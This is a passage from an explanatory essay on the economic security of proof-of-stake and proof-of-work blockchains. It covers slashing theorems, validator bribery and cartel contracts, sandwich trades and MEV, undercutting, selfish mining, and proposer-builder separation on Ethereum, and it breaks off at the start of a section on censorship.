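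Suppose an attacker holds 40 of the 100 ether staked on a chain. If the protocol takes 33 of those 40 after an attack and leaves the honest validators' 60 untouched, both conditions hold. They would also hold if the protocol took only one ether. The definition leaves out whatever the attacker stole or won by betting against the currency, so a protocol can have the property and still be profitable to attack. The theorems about the property cover only whether punishment reaches the right people, not whether the fine exceeds the attacker's gain.

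The first theorem covers chains that, like Bitcoin, keep running when honest participants go offline without warning. No such chain can have the property against an attacker with half the hashpower or stake, even if messages are guaranteed to arrive within a known time.

The proof divides the participants into two equal groups. The honest group writes a public history. The dishonest group stays silent and privately writes its own, exactly as honest participants would if everyone else had gone offline, then publishes it. A newcomer sees two complete histories and cannot tell which group was silent on purpose. Any rule that fined the dishonest group would fine the honest one if the roles were reversed. The dishonest group has also not signed contradictory statements, since it took part in only one history.

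This rules out targeted punishment on Bitcoin and on proof-of-stake chains that only follow the longest branch. Ethereum therefore needed both stake and finality to guarantee that only guilty validators would be punished.

The second theorem assumes that all honest stakeholders stay online but that message delays have no known limit. No protocol of the usual kind, which keeps running as long as the attacker has less than a third of the stake, can then have the property against an attacker with a third or more, because of the three-group attack described earlier. The attackers leave proof this time, but it may arrive after they have sold their stake, in which case they avoid both the fine and any fall in the price.

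A protocol can raise this limit by weakening its guarantee to keep running. If it is guaranteed to keep running only when attackers hold at most a share r, the impossibility begins at an attacker share of 1 − 2r. With r at 20%, that is 60%.

### A protocol that can punish in time

The positive theorem requires both that honest stakeholders stay online and that messages arrive within a known time, even during an attack. That time limit can be long, perhaps a day or a week, and can allow for validators contacting each other outside the network. Under these conditions, Budish and colleagues design a proof-of-stake protocol that has the property against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake. The protocol runs at normal speed until an attack occurs.

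Slashing requires proof of guilt, which conflicting votes provide. That proof must reach every honest validator before the attackers can withdraw their stake. The honest validators must then agree on a ledger without the attackers' stake, even though the attackers have just shown that they can disrupt agreement.

The protocol has three rounds of voting instead of the usual two so that the proof arrives in time. It also keeps stake locked long enough for the proof to spread. It then switches to Dolev-Strong, a slow older method in which validators wait for the maximum message delay between rounds, to agree on a new starting block that confiscates at least a third of the total stake.

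Each part of the design depends on the attacker having less than two thirds of the stake. Every confirmed block needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so at least one honest validator must have voted for it. After the confiscation, two thirds of the original stake is left, and the honest validators own more than half of it. An attacker with two thirds could finalize a second history without any honest vote and reveal it only after withdrawing its stake.

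Even in this favourable case, the attacker may keep a substantial part of its stake, because only a third of the total stake has to misbehave and the attacker's other validators can act honestly. An attacker with 40% of the total stake therefore keeps a sixth of its holdings, and one with 60% keeps four ninths.

Budish and colleagues use these results to explain parts of Ethereum's design. The inactivity leak gives validators a reason to stay online, as the positive theorem requires. Withdrawal delays ensure that stake can still be slashed when proof of misbehavior arrives. But Ethereum uses a different protocol with fewer voting rounds, so the theorem supports its general approach but doesn't prove that Ethereum has the property.

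A validator that voluntarily leaves Ethereum remains slashable for at least 27 hours, much less than the four months that Buterin and Griffith suggested. The exit queue gives more protection against a large attacker, because at most 256 ether can leave per epoch. If 16 million ether is staked, an attacker with a third of it needs about three months to withdraw it all. Developers plan to make exits four times faster, which would reduce this to 23 days. The notes from one of their calls, *cl breakout*, list the safety of this change as an open question, but not one serious enough to delay it.

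Once validators have withdrawn their stake, they can sign a conflicting version of the chain's distant past without being slashed. The protocol therefore relies on nodes refusing to revert any block they have already seen finalized. Buterin and Griffith assume that users connect at least every month or two. Users who have been away for longer, or are connecting for the first time, have to ask a trusted source which history is the real one.

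### How often slashing happens

Slashings on Ethereum have mostly been accidents. Edgington attributes every known case but one to operators who ran the same keys on two machines. The exception was a proposer who attacked a relay, an intermediary in the sale of blocks. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) also describe operator error as a common cause, but they argue that a large enough coalition could block its own punishment.

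None of the early slashing episodes was large. Developers introduced the correlation penalty with a multiplier of one, then raised it to two and then three, and Edgington reports that no offender paid any of the penalty during that time. Even at a multiplier of one, the penalty would have rounded down to zero only if less than a thirty-second of the stake had been slashed within 36 days. Every episode must therefore have been smaller than that, far short of the third needed to finalize conflicting checkpoints.

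This record is good evidence that the code catches careless operators, but weaker evidence that slashing deters attackers, since an attack may have seemed unprofitable or too hard to organize even without slashing. Edgington argued that the initial penalty had only punished small operators for configuration mistakes and should be abolished. The Electra upgrade kept the penalty but reduced it by a factor of 128.

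He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, concluded from data on Beaconcha.in, a website that displays Ethereum's records, that more than 75% of offences had gone unpunished. They left open whether the cause was a flaw in Ethereum's incentives or a software bug. A reply on HackMD with the same title says that its author and others could not verify the claim. It disputes one of the paper's examples, validator 5942, which had supposedly cast two conflicting votes that appeared four blocks apart. One disputed example does not refute the 75% estimate, but the estimate is too doubtful to count as evidence that most offenders escape.

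## Bribery and coordination among validators who can be slashed

Ethereum slashes validators only for contradictory signatures, so a briber can pay them for other actions without getting them slashed. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues wrote and tested three contracts for such bribes. One buys votes for a competing block, one pays validators to leave, and one auctions influence over the random draw that selects proposers.

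### Buying votes for a competing block

Suppose Ines is due to propose two blocks in a row, and the block just before hers contains a profitable trade that she would like to make herself. She uses the first contract, PayToAttest, to remove that block:

- In the first slot, an honest proposer publishes block H. Ines pays committee members to vote for H's parent instead. These votes favour neither branch, because both branches descend from the parent.
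- In the second slot, Ines publishes a rival block on top of the parent and pays the next committee to vote for it. Honest members vote for H.
- In the third slot, she publishes another block on top of her first. It arrives on time, so it gets the temporary bonus of 40% of a committee's votes.

Let α be Ines's share of all stake and β the share of the remaining stake that accepts bribes. Block H has the honest votes of two committees. Ines has one committee's votes, from her own validators and the bribed ones, plus the bonus. Measured in whole committees, her branch wins if

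2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

If Ines owns 10% of the stake, this becomes 1.8(1 − β) ≤ 0.5 + 0.9β, so β must be at least 1.3/2.7, or about 48%. That is 43% of all stake, and her own 10% brings the total to 53%. The total is the same whatever Ines owns, because the condition reduces to 2h ≤ 1.4 − h, where h is the honest share of all stake, so h can be at most 46.7%. The briber and the validators she pays must therefore hold a majority between them, although Soóki-Tóth and colleagues describe the attack as one that a briber without a majority can carry out.

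The bribe only has to exceed the reward a validator gives up by voting for the wrong block. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues put the total below 0.09 ether, or $334 at the time, for every combination of α and β for which the attack works. Ethereum had about 1.1 million validators, so a committee had about 35,000 members, and the briber would pay about 15,000 of them roughly two cents each. The published formula counts one committee although the attack bribes two, so the total may be twice as high. Even then, it would be well below the extractable value in a typical block.

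Checking the votes is cheap too. Since an upgrade in May 2025, validators who vote for the same block sign the same message, so anyone can combine thousands of signatures and verify them in one step. Developers intended the change to make voting more efficient, but it also lets a contract verify a bribed committee's votes for about $1.50.

The hard part is finding enough validators who will take the bribe. A committee votes within seconds of seeing a block, so validators would need software that accepts bribes automatically. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect rational validators to run such software, as traders already do to capture extractable value, but β is an assumption in their model, not a measurement. Ines also has to wait for two consecutive slots of her own right after an honest proposer's slot. This would happen about 65 times a day if she held 10% of the stake, and less than once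 a day if she held 1%.

The attack removes a block that is 24 seconds old, whereas finality takes about 13 minutes. Each bribed validator signs only one vote per epoch, so none of them signs contradictory votes. Reversing a finalized block would still require slashable votes, so a merchant who waits for finality loses nothing to Ines. The likely victims are traders whose profits depend on the order of transactions within a few seconds. Researchers have proposed finalizing each block almost as soon as it appears, which would also stop this attack.

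### Buying exits and selling randomness

The second contract, PayToExit, pays validators to leave, which raises the share of everyone who stays. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues apply it to Lido, the largest staking organization, which controlled 23.9% of the stake in 2025, or about 268,500 validators. If 318,000 of the other validators left, Lido would have a third of the remaining stake, enough to halt finality.

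The optimal bribe is 9.23 ether, which is about nine years of the income a validator would earn by staying while the others left, discounted at 8% a year. That income is 1.48 ether a year, or about 4.6% on 32 ether. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues call this bribe accessible to a motivated attacker, but it pays for only one exit. All 318,000 exits would cost 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion at September 2025 prices. Lido could also reach a third by adding 159,000 validators of its own. That would take 5.1 million ether, but Lido would still own it afterwards.

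The model may overestimate the bribe, since it assumes that withdrawn ether earns nothing elsewhere. But other parts of the model favour the attacker. It leaves out the exit queue, which would stretch the exits over six months, during which newcomers could join to collect the higher rewards. A bribed validator could also take the money and rejoin under a new address. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest paying the bribe in instalments for as long as the ether stays withdrawn, but they have not built this version. They also find that larger staking rewards alone would never repay the briber, who would need over 250,000 ether a year in profit from some other source.

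The third contract, PayToBias, sells influence over the random number that Ethereum uses to choose proposers. Every proposer in an epoch adds a signature to this number. She cannot change her signature, but she can leave it out by withholding her block. A proposer with the last two slots of an epoch can therefore choose among four results, and one with the last k slots can choose among 2^k. The result determines who proposes blocks two epochs later.

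PayToBias turns this choice into an auction. The seller reveals her signatures, others bid for the result they want, and she publishes or withholds her blocks accordingly. She then has about 27 hours to prove to the contract which slots were empty and collect the winning bids. The bids have to cover the income she loses from any block she withholds. She risks no slashing, because a slot missed deliberately looks the same as one missed because a machine crashed.

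### Two stable outcomes

Reversing finality requires acts that the protocol can punish. Karakostas and colleagues study which outcomes are stable when validators can be punished this way, meaning that no validator would gain by changing only her own decision.

Suppose ten equal validators each own $1 million of the coins on a chain that does not yet have slashing. If four of them sign conflicting blocks, the attack succeeds and the coin loses half its value. A briber offers each validator $50,000 to sign conflicting blocks. If everyone else is honest, a validator who accepts gains $50,000 and causes no damage, so universal honesty is unstable. If everyone else accepts, she cannot stop the attack by refusing, so she accepts too.

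The outcome in which exactly three validators accept is also stable. A fourth would gain $50,000 but trigger the attack and lose $500,000, so she refuses. The three keep their bribes and the attack fails.

If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, it becomes stable for all validators to stay honest, because a validator who accepts the bribe alone earns nothing. But it is also stable for all of them to accept the bribe.

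Suppose the $1 million is a deposit that the protocol confiscates from anyone who signs conflicting blocks, and the briber raises the offer to $600,000 for signing them. If the other validators are honest, a validator who accepts loses $1 million, so she refuses. If the others all accept, the coin loses half its value whatever she does. Refusing then saves her only $500,000, so she takes the $600,000.

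| Bribe | Is it stable for everyone to be honest? | Is it stable for everyone to accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the act, no slashing | No | Yes |
| Paid only on success, no slashing | Yes | Yes |
| Paid for the act, with slashing | Yes, if the bribe is no more than the deposit's normal value | Yes, if the bribe exceeds the deposit's value after the attack |

In this example, slashing removes the bad outcome only if the bribes are below $500,000. The more an attack damages the currency, the less a validator saves by refusing the bribe. If the coin became worthless, even a small bribe would be enough to keep every validator cooperating with the briber.

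Karakostas and colleagues derive the same conditions for dilution, in which a chain withholds newly issued coins from offenders instead of taking a deposit. Validators don't have to lock up money, but they are likely to have less to lose. If each validator in the example expected $40,000 of new coins, the threat of losing them would not deter her from taking a $50,000 bribe.

They also show that if the total budget for bribes is at most a third of all deposits, there is a stable outcome in which too few validators accept for the attack to succeed. For Ethereum in January 2024, that limit was $21.5 billion. An attack could still succeed for much less. If a successful attack cut the price of ether by 90%, the $64.6 billion of deposits would be worth about $6.5 billion, and bribes totalling slightly more than that could make it stable for everyone to accept.

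The theorems do not predict which stable outcome validators would reach, since that depends on what each validator expects the others to do. They also assume that the protocol always carries out its penalties, and they cover only offences that leave proof.

### Signing up for a cartel

*Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes how validators could form a cartel without a briber. One validator posts a public contract inviting others to join, which lets validators discover each other's intentions. Once the members have enough voting power to run the chain, enrolment closes, and they ignore all messages from everyone else and share the rewards.

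Suppose there are ten equal validators and eight places in the cartel. Each member earns an eighth of the rewards instead of a tenth, and the two outsiders earn nothing. The validator who posted the contract is sure of a place. The other nine compete for seven places, so each can expect an average of 7/9 × 1/8, or 9.7% of the rewards, slightly less than the 10% she earned before. But none of them gains by refusing to sign up, because a validator who refuses earns nothing if the cartel forms. Yeo and Zhang compare this to a tragedy of the commons.

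The model assumes that the reward per block is fixed and that nobody notices if the cartel excludes fewer than a known number of validators. Exclusion would be less profitable if a chain paid more per block when more validators took part. Yeo and Zhang doubt that this would stop a cartel, which could adopt its own reward rule through a hard fork, although users would have to accept it. They consider penalties futile because the cartel decides which ones enter the ledger.

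They think the most likely reason nobody has observed such a cartel is that small exclusions are mistaken for network delays. This is possible but hard to test. They also mention that real validators are not perfectly rational, and that posting the contract leaves public evidence against its author.

A contract on a different blockchain would be harder for the attacked chain to remove. *Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (Zhang, Bastankhah and colleagues, 2023) presents one, funded by a wealthy organizer called a magnate. According to Chung and Liu-Zhang's summary, the contract makes collusion on any blockchain that relies on incentives strictly better for each participant once the others collude. Zhang and colleagues conclude that assuming participants are rational adds no security and may create a false sense of it.

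### Too late to slash

The usual argument for slashing is that it makes accomplices expensive to find. Without it, a validator could sign two conflicting blocks and see who followed, with no penalty if nobody did. With slashing, she can lose her stake for those two signatures, which she has to produce before she knows whether anyone will join. Chung and Liu-Zhang argue in *Too Late to Slash* that she can find accomplices without signing anything contradictory.

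Their argument starts from the fact that a validator is not penalized until the validators finalize a block containing the evidence against it. The accused validators therefore help decide whether they are punished. Karakostas and colleagues treated the penalty as certain and so left out this step.

The validators also need a safe way to express interest. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's scheme, they register with a public contract by signing a statement that they are willing to attack. The contract looks up each validator's stake and cancels the attack if the total is too small at the deadline. Nobody has signed conflicting blocks by then, so nobody has committed an offence under the usual slashing rules.

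If a coalition's combined stake is large enough, its members finalize two conflicting blocks. They exclude every transaction that would slash one of them, include their own withdrawal requests, and leave with their full stake. Chung and Liu-Zhang define the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of stake at which any coalition can finalize two conflicting blocks by itself and decide which transactions enter both branches. They give no figure for it. On Ethereum it would be about two thirds, because a coalition needs that much to finalize each branch without honest votes.

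Suppose there are 100 validators with 32 ether each, an attack needs 67 of them, and a successful attack earns each member 0.01 ether. If 60 validators register, the contract cancels the attack and they neither gain nor lose. If 70 register, each gains 0.01 ether. A willing validator who stays out gains nothing in either case, so she does at least as well by registering, however many others she expects to join.

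The size of the deposit does not affect this calculation, because in the model validators have no chance of losing it once the coalition has formed. Even a gain of 0.01 ether therefore exceeds the expected fine on a stake of 32 ether, which contradicts the premise that the fine exceeds the gain.

The theorem shows only that the attack is one stable outcome. Everyone staying out is also stable, because a single validator gains nothing by registering if nobody else does.

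### Informers, free riders and infiltrators

A coalition of attackers has a free-rider problem. In the basic version of the scheme, every registered member shares the gain, including one who never signs the conflicting blocks. If she expects enough others to sign, she can hold back and leave no evidence against herself. Any member who doubts that the attack will succeed also has a reason to hold back. If too many do, those who signed are exposed to slashing.

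Members could also inform on each other if the protocol pays for evidence. To deter this, Chung and Liu-Zhang require each member to put down a deposit, separate from her stake, when she registers. The contract destroys all the deposits if the protocol slashes any member. Each deposit is at least as large as all the rewards its owner could collect by reporting everyone else, so an informer would lose at least as much as she gained. The contract returns a deposit only after every member has withdrawn, and only to a member who proves that she signed both blocks, so a member who doesn't sign both also loses her deposit.

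But the deposits would be enormous on a chain with many separate owners. Ethereum pays an informer 1/4096 of the offender's stake, so with 36 million ether staked, as in 2025, reporting everyone would earn about 8,800 ether. The theorem therefore requires the owner of a single 32-ether validator to deposit about 8,800 ether, and the deposits for two thirds of all validators would total more than 180 times the ether staked. Smaller deposits might be enough in practice, since informers would compete for the same rewards. The scheme suits a chain with a few large owners much better, since ten owners with equal shares of the stake would each need to deposit only about 7,900 ether.

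A protocol could respond by punishing registration itself. To get around this, Chung and Liu-Zhang have validators register through new accounts that nobody can link to them. If the protocol punished a validator for owning such an account, it might punish an honest one, since someone else could have opened the account. To stop validators from registering several times, the contract takes a deposit for each account, worth at least twice the gain, and returns only one deposit per validator.

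These anonymous accounts would also make it easy to infiltrate the coalition. If only 40 of the 100 validators were willing to join, an opponent of the attack could open 27 false accounts to bring the total to 67. At the minimum deposit of 0.02 ether each, this would cost 0.54 ether. The 40 would then publish conflicting signatures without enough stake to protect themselves. The model excludes this case by assuming that honest validators never open accounts and that the others open them only for profit. A larger deposit would make infiltration more expensive but also tie up more of the members' money.

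### Getting the stake out

Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized and say they did not aim to design a usable attack. A coalition at the monopoly threshold is much larger than the third of the stake that can break finality with help from network delays. Their result is compatible with Budish and colleagues' theorem that a protocol can punish attackers in time, because that theorem covers only attackers with less than two thirds of the stake.

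The model keeps the set of validators fixed until all the attackers withdraw together. On Ethereum, they would have to queue to withdraw. Withdrawing two thirds of 36 million ether (24 million) would take almost 14 months at the present limit, or about three and a half months under the planned faster exits. The coalition would have to keep the evidence out of both branches the whole time.

The coalition would also get weaker as its members left. Suppose it starts with 67 of 100 equal validators. After 34 withdraw, it has 33 of the remaining 66, which is not a majority. Those 33 could not be sure of keeping reports against them out of the chain. Members can foresee this, so each has a reason to demand an early place in the queue and to stay out of the attack without one.

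The model also leaves out any fall in the coin's price. If the attack lowered the price by 10%, a validator with 32 ether would lose the equivalent of 3.2 ether, far more than the 0.01 she gained. She would refuse to register if the attack depended on her. But if the coalition had more members than it needed, she would suffer the loss anyway and still gain 0.01 ether by joining. The price fall therefore undermines the claim that any gain is enough, but it does not make the attack unstable when the coalition has surplus members.

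Finally, the result covers only penalties that the protocol itself carries out. Chung and Liu-Zhang accept that people outside the protocol may be able to punish the attackers, and suggest that this may be the only effective remedy. Everyone who runs a node could see two conflicting finalized histories. While the attackers waited months in the exit queue, users, exchanges and developers could agree to continue with a version of the ledger that confiscates the attackers' stake. The attackers could keep the evidence out of their blocks, but anyone could publish it elsewhere.

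## Markets in transaction order

A proposer can earn more than the protocol pays it, without risking a fine, because it chooses which transactions go into its block and in what order, and traders will pay to influence that choice. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) called the profit available from this control miner extractable value (MEV). The abbreviation is still used, although Ethereum has since replaced its miners with validators.

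### A sandwich trade

Much of this value comes from decentralized exchanges, smart contracts that let people trade one coin for another. Some of them hold a reserve of both coins and set the price by a formula. Suppose such a contract holds 100 ether and 13,200 units of a token, and every trade must keep the product of the two reserves at 1,320,000. Dana wants to buy tokens with 10 ether. Her purchase would raise the ether reserve to 110, so the token reserve would fall to 12,000 and she would receive 1,200 tokens.

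Dana's transaction waits in public view before it enters a block. Sven is a searcher, a trader who uses automated software to look for pending transactions he can profit from. He arranges to buy just before Dana and sell just after her.

| Trade | Ether reserve afterwards | Token reserve afterwards | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sven buys with 10 ether | 110 | 12,000 | 1,200 tokens |
| Dana buys with 10 ether | 120 | 11,000 | 1,000 tokens |
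| Sven sells 1,200 tokens | 108.2 | 12,200 | 11.8 ether |

Sven gains 1.8 ether before fees, and Dana receives 200 fewer tokens, worth about 1.5 ether at the starting price. Traders call this a sandwich. Dana can limit her loss by setting a minimum number of tokens she will accept. If she sets it at 1,100, Sven can spend only about 4.7 ether before her trade, and his profit falls to 0.9 ether. A stricter minimum would protect her better, but it would also make an ordinary price change more likely to cancel her trade.

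Arbitrage is less harmful. In an example from Daian and colleagues, a searcher buys a token for 2 ether, sells it for 3 elsewhere, and puts both trades in a single transaction that cancels both if either fails. The searcher earns 1 ether and risks only the transaction fee. Exchanges that set prices by formula depend on such trades to keep their prices in line with the rest of the market.

### Bidding for position

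Only the first searcher to reach a price gap profits from it, and the block producer decides who is first. When Daian and colleagues studied Ethereum, searchers competed by resubmitting the same transaction with a higher fee, often within a fraction of a second. One widely used program accepted a replacement only if it raised the bid by at least 12.5%, so six raises at least doubled a bid. The losers usually paid too, because miners included their failed transactions and collected the fees.

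Over time, the bots' typical raises settled close to the minimum. Daian and colleagues show that two bidders can keep the bidding slow if each is ready to bid the entire profit as soon as the other breaks the pattern. They do not claim that the bots followed exactly this strategy. Slower bidding left more of the profit with the bots and less with the miners.

These bids amount to a standing offer to every block producer. Whoever adds the next block can collect the money without meeting the bidder or agreeing to anything in advance. The bribery contracts described earlier needed careful design to achieve this.

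### Where a fee ends and a bribe begins

A searcher's bid resembles a bribe in that an outsider pays an enforcer to produce a different block than it otherwise would. One way to distinguish them is to call the payment a fee, rather than a bribe, when it buys a choice that the protocol leaves open and not a deviation from the protocol.

| Payment | What it buys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sven pays to have his trades placed around Dana's | An order of transactions that the rules allow | Fee |
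| A thief offers a huge fee that exists only on a branch reversing a payment | Work on a branch that the fork-choice rule rejects | Bribe |
| Ines pays committee members to vote for an older block | Votes that break the fork-choice rule | Bribe |
| A bidder pays a proposer to withhold her block and change the random draw | An empty slot where the protocol calls for a block | Bribe |
| A rival pays one proposer to leave out Dana's payment | An omission that the validity rules allow | Fee |

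The thief's offer takes the form of a transaction fee, so a payment's form does not show whether it is a bribe. Slashing does not show this either, because Ethereum would not slash anyone for accepting the payments in this table.

The criterion also does not depend on harm. Sven's payment is a fee even though it costs Dana 1.5 ether. It would be a bribe on a chain whose rules required transactions to run in order of arrival.

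The payment to omit Dana's transaction is the hardest case. The rival can delay her by twelve seconds by paying one proposer, or freeze her coins for a day by paying all 7,200 proposers that day. Either way, each proposer does only what the protocol allows. The criterion works for single acts but misses their combined harm. Inclusion lists are meant to close this gap by making the omission itself a deviation from the protocol.

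### Rewriting blocks to take their profits

Fees for ordering can give miners a reason to break the rules when past blocks contain enough value. Daian and colleagues describe a time-bandit attack, in which a miner replaces old blocks to take the profitable trades inside them.

Suppose a token's price rises from $1 to $3, and people had spent $1 million on it at the lower price during the previous 24 hours. A miner who rewrites that day's blocks can take the buying side of every trade, getting a million tokens for $1 million and selling them for $3 million. In March 2019, renting a majority of Ethereum's hashpower for a day cost about $1.78 million, according to a website that tracks hashpower prices, which would leave the attacker with a profit of about $220,000.

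A time-bandit attacker profits from contracts that trade automatically with anyone, so unlike a double-spender, it does not need a victim who will hand over valuable goods. The value at risk, which Budish found hard to estimate, therefore grows with trading on the chain. In July 2018, decentralized exchanges on Ethereum handled $1.5 billion of trades, while a majority of the hashpower for a month would have cost about $56 million. An attacker who captured 4% of the trading volume would have covered that cost, though Daian and colleagues concede that the share open to theft is hard to estimate.

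The example probably overstates the profit. The attacker has to sell a million tokens at $3 just after rewriting a whole day of transactions, and on an exchange that sets prices by formula, each sale lowers the price of the next. Several attackers might also compete to rewrite the same day. But the calculation leaves out the block rewards the attacker would collect, which could pay for much of the rented hashpower.

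On Ethereum today, finality confines such an attack to the most recent blocks. Ines's attack in the earlier example was a one-block version.

### Undercutting

Bitcoin halves its issue of new coins about every four years and will stop issuing them around 2140, after which miners will earn only fees. In 2016 Carlsten and co-authors argued that this would make the chain unstable, because a miner could gain by replacing a block that had collected unusually high fees. They called this strategy undercutting.

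Suppose blocks create no new coins, $100,000 of fees are waiting, and Leo collects all of them in his block. Another $10,000 arrives while miners work on the next block. Nora can extend Leo's block and collect $10,000, or try to mine a rival block that collects $60,000 and leaves $50,000 behind. If she finds the rival block, the two branches are equally long, but the next miner can collect $50,000 on Nora's branch and only $10,000 on Leo's. *An Efficient Dynamic Transaction Storage Mechanism for Sustainable High Throughput Bitcoin* (2024) explains that the next miner earns more by extending the block that leaves the most fees than by following the usual rule of extending the block it saw first.

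Nora gains by undercutting if her block wins more than one time in six. If every block also paid $250,000 in new coins, she would be giving up $260,000 for a chance at $310,000, so her block would have to win 84% of the time. A large fixed reward protects the chain by making every block worth almost the same.

*Fee-Redistribution Smart Contracts for Transaction-Fee-Based Regime of Blockchains* (2023) reports that simulations by Carlsten and co-authors suggested at least 66% of miners must keep to the usual rule. The paper also relays the objection that the model lets a block collect every waiting fee, however many transactions there are. Real blocks fill up. If Leo's block had room for only $40,000 of the fees, $60,000 would be left for whoever extended it, and Nora would have much less reason to replace it. *Bitcoin under Volatile Block Rewards* (2024) makes the same criticism, but adds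 that the original analysis considered only a basic form of selfish mining and overlooked better strategies, so it could understate the danger.

Miners can protect themselves by leaving some fees for the next block. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) proposes making this a rule. A miner would receive part of the fees at once, and the rest would go into contracts that pay later miners a steady fraction of what has accumulated. If Leo kept only $20,000 of his $100,000, his block would be a less attractive target. But users in a hurry could avoid the rule by paying miners outside the chain.

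Extractable value can cause the problem sooner, while new coins are still being issued, because it can make one block far more valuable than its neighbours. In January 2019 an error in an exchange's pricing formula let a trader make almost 101.6 ether in a single Ethereum block, which had a fixed reward of 3 ether and ordinary fees of 0.022 ether. Pure arbitrage was worth more than all the transaction fees in only about one block in 300, though Daian and colleagues counted only the simplest kind of arbitrage and treat their figures as lower bounds.

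### Selfish mining when rewards vary

Bitcoin miners occasionally get windfalls too. In August 2024 a protocol called Babylon began letting people lock up bitcoins, up to a total of 1,000, and users rushed to get in. Bahrani, Neuder and Weinberg report in *Selfish Mining Under General Stochastic Rewards* that fees jumped from 0.138 to 9.515 bitcoins from one block to the next. Fees averaged 9.64 bitcoins over the seven blocks that the rush lasted, so the 3.125 new coins in each block made up only about a quarter of miners' income.

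Uneven block rewards help a selfish miner such as Rosa, who withholds blocks to waste other miners' work. She can set a cutoff, publish blocks worth more than that at once to avoid losing them in a tie, and hide only the rest. When other miners' blocks are discarded, the fees in them become available again, and Rosa can collect them. She may therefore profit immediately, without waiting for the mining difficulty to fall.

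Bahrani and colleagues calculate that a miner who considers both new coins and fees needs about 22% less hashpower for selfish mining to be profitable than one who considers only new coins. A reduction of that size would lower the worst-case threshold from a third of total hashpower to about 26%. The model assumes that messages arrive instantly and that rewards depend only on chance and the time since the previous block. It describes an incentive, and nobody has shown that Bitcoin miners act on it.

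### Selling the right to build a block

Finding the most profitable order of transactions takes fast software, trading skill and access to other people's orders. If each proposer had to do this alone, a large staking company might make 0.1 ether from a block where a person with one validator made 0.02. The company could then pay its customers a better return and attract more stake. To avoid this, proposer-builder separation lets the small validator sell the right to build its block to a specialist.

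Most Ethereum proposers use an outside service called MEV-Boost, and the sale works as follows:

1. Searchers send their transactions and bids to builders.
2. Each builder assembles a complete block and sends it to a relay, along with an offer to the proposer.
3. The relay checks the block and shows the proposer only its header and the price.
4. The proposer signs the header with the best offer.
5. The relay publishes the full block.

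The relay is needed because neither the proposer nor the builder can safely go first. A proposer who saw the full block before signing could copy its trades and refuse to pay. A builder who received the signature first could withhold the block and leave the proposer with an empty slot. Both must therefore trust the relay, which has no stake to lose if it leaks a block or fails to publish one.

In April 2023, a proposer tricked a relay into revealing private transactions and used them to take about $20 million, as Bahrani and colleagues recount. The penalty for breaking the protocol's rules this way was one ether, or about $2,600. Even losing its entire 32-ether stake would have cost the proposer only about $83,000. Nobody bribed the proposer, because the trades were profitable enough. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise that the fine exceeds the gain. Ethereum has since cut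 the initial fine.

The auction seems to have achieved its main purpose. Bahrani and colleagues report that over 90% of Ethereum blocks come from it, and describe its aim as fairness, meaning that validators should earn about the same extractable value per unit of stake. The owner of one validator among 1.1 million proposes a block about every five months, but can then sell it for the same price as a company with 100,000 validators could. Without the auction, stake would probably concentrate faster.

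### Why a few builders win

A few builders now assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, and private order flow is an important reason. Many users and searchers send their transactions directly to a builder, either to hide them from traders who would exploit them or because the builder gives back part of the profit. Other builders cannot include transactions they never see.

Suppose every builder can make 0.05 ether from the public transactions in a block. One builder also has private orders worth 0.04 ether, and its closest rival has private orders worth 0.01. The rival can bid at most 0.06 without losing money, so the first builder wins with a slightly higher bid and keeps almost 0.03. It can spend some of that profit to attract more private orders. Searchers also prefer a builder that wins often, because their trades are more likely to reach the next block. A small advantage can therefore grow,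 and a newcomer has to pay for orders before it has won any blocks.

The proposer also loses from this. In the example, it sells a block worth 0.09 ether for about 0.06. If a second builder had equally valuable private orders, competition would push the price close to 0.09.

Builders decide what goes into almost every block, so a dominant builder that refused certain transactions could delay them on much of the chain. The number of validators is therefore a poor guide to how many parties an outsider would have to pay to influence which transactions are included. Builders do not vote on blocks, though, so even a dominant one cannot finalize a false history or reverse a payment.

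The auction also leaves the value of each block unchanged. A proposer whose block contains an exceptional trade can sell the block for a good price, but the next proposer still has the same reason to try to replace it.

### Moving the sale into the protocol

The Glamsterdam upgrade would make the sale part of Ethereum's own rules through the proposal EIP-7732. The proposer commits to a builder's bid in its block, and the builder then publishes the transactions separately. The protocol takes the payment from the builder's deposit, so the proposer is paid even if the builder never delivers. A committee of validators votes on whether the builder revealed its data on time (Chowdhary 2026, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*). Proposers would no longer need a relay to guarantee the exchange. The upgrade would also extend the time for a block's data to spread from about two seconds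 to about nine, according to iProUP's *Ethereum prepara un cambio clave*.

The extra time gives builders a new option to withhold a block's transactions after bidding on it. Suppose a builder has bid 0.09 ether for a block that contains a large trade of its own, and the market moves before it has to publish. If the trade would now lose 0.5 ether, the builder loses less by withholding the transactions and forfeiting its bid. The proposer still gets its money, but users' payments must wait for another block. The committee can tell that the data did not arrive, but not whether the builder withheld it on purpose.

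EIP-7732 also does not address private order flow. A builder with exclusive orders can outbid its rivals inside the protocol as it does outside, and sandwich trades remain valid.

Developers have tentatively proposed 26 January 2027 for the upgrade, depending on a trial on the Hoodi test network on 15 December, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026). They had earlier aimed for December, but a different part of the upgrade raises the price of storing data and could break existing contracts. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces Delay Into 2027* reports that some affected projects expected to need until 10 January to fix their code, and that redesigning the new prices could push the upgrade to April or May. In late November Buterin wrote that Glamsterdam "should not be rushed", according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against Rushing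 Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Over Contract Risks*.

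## Censorship and the protocols designed to resist it

Slashing can't deter builders from leaving out payments, because Ethereum's rules allow it, so researchers have looked for ways to make censorship expensive instead.

### The cost of keeping a payment out

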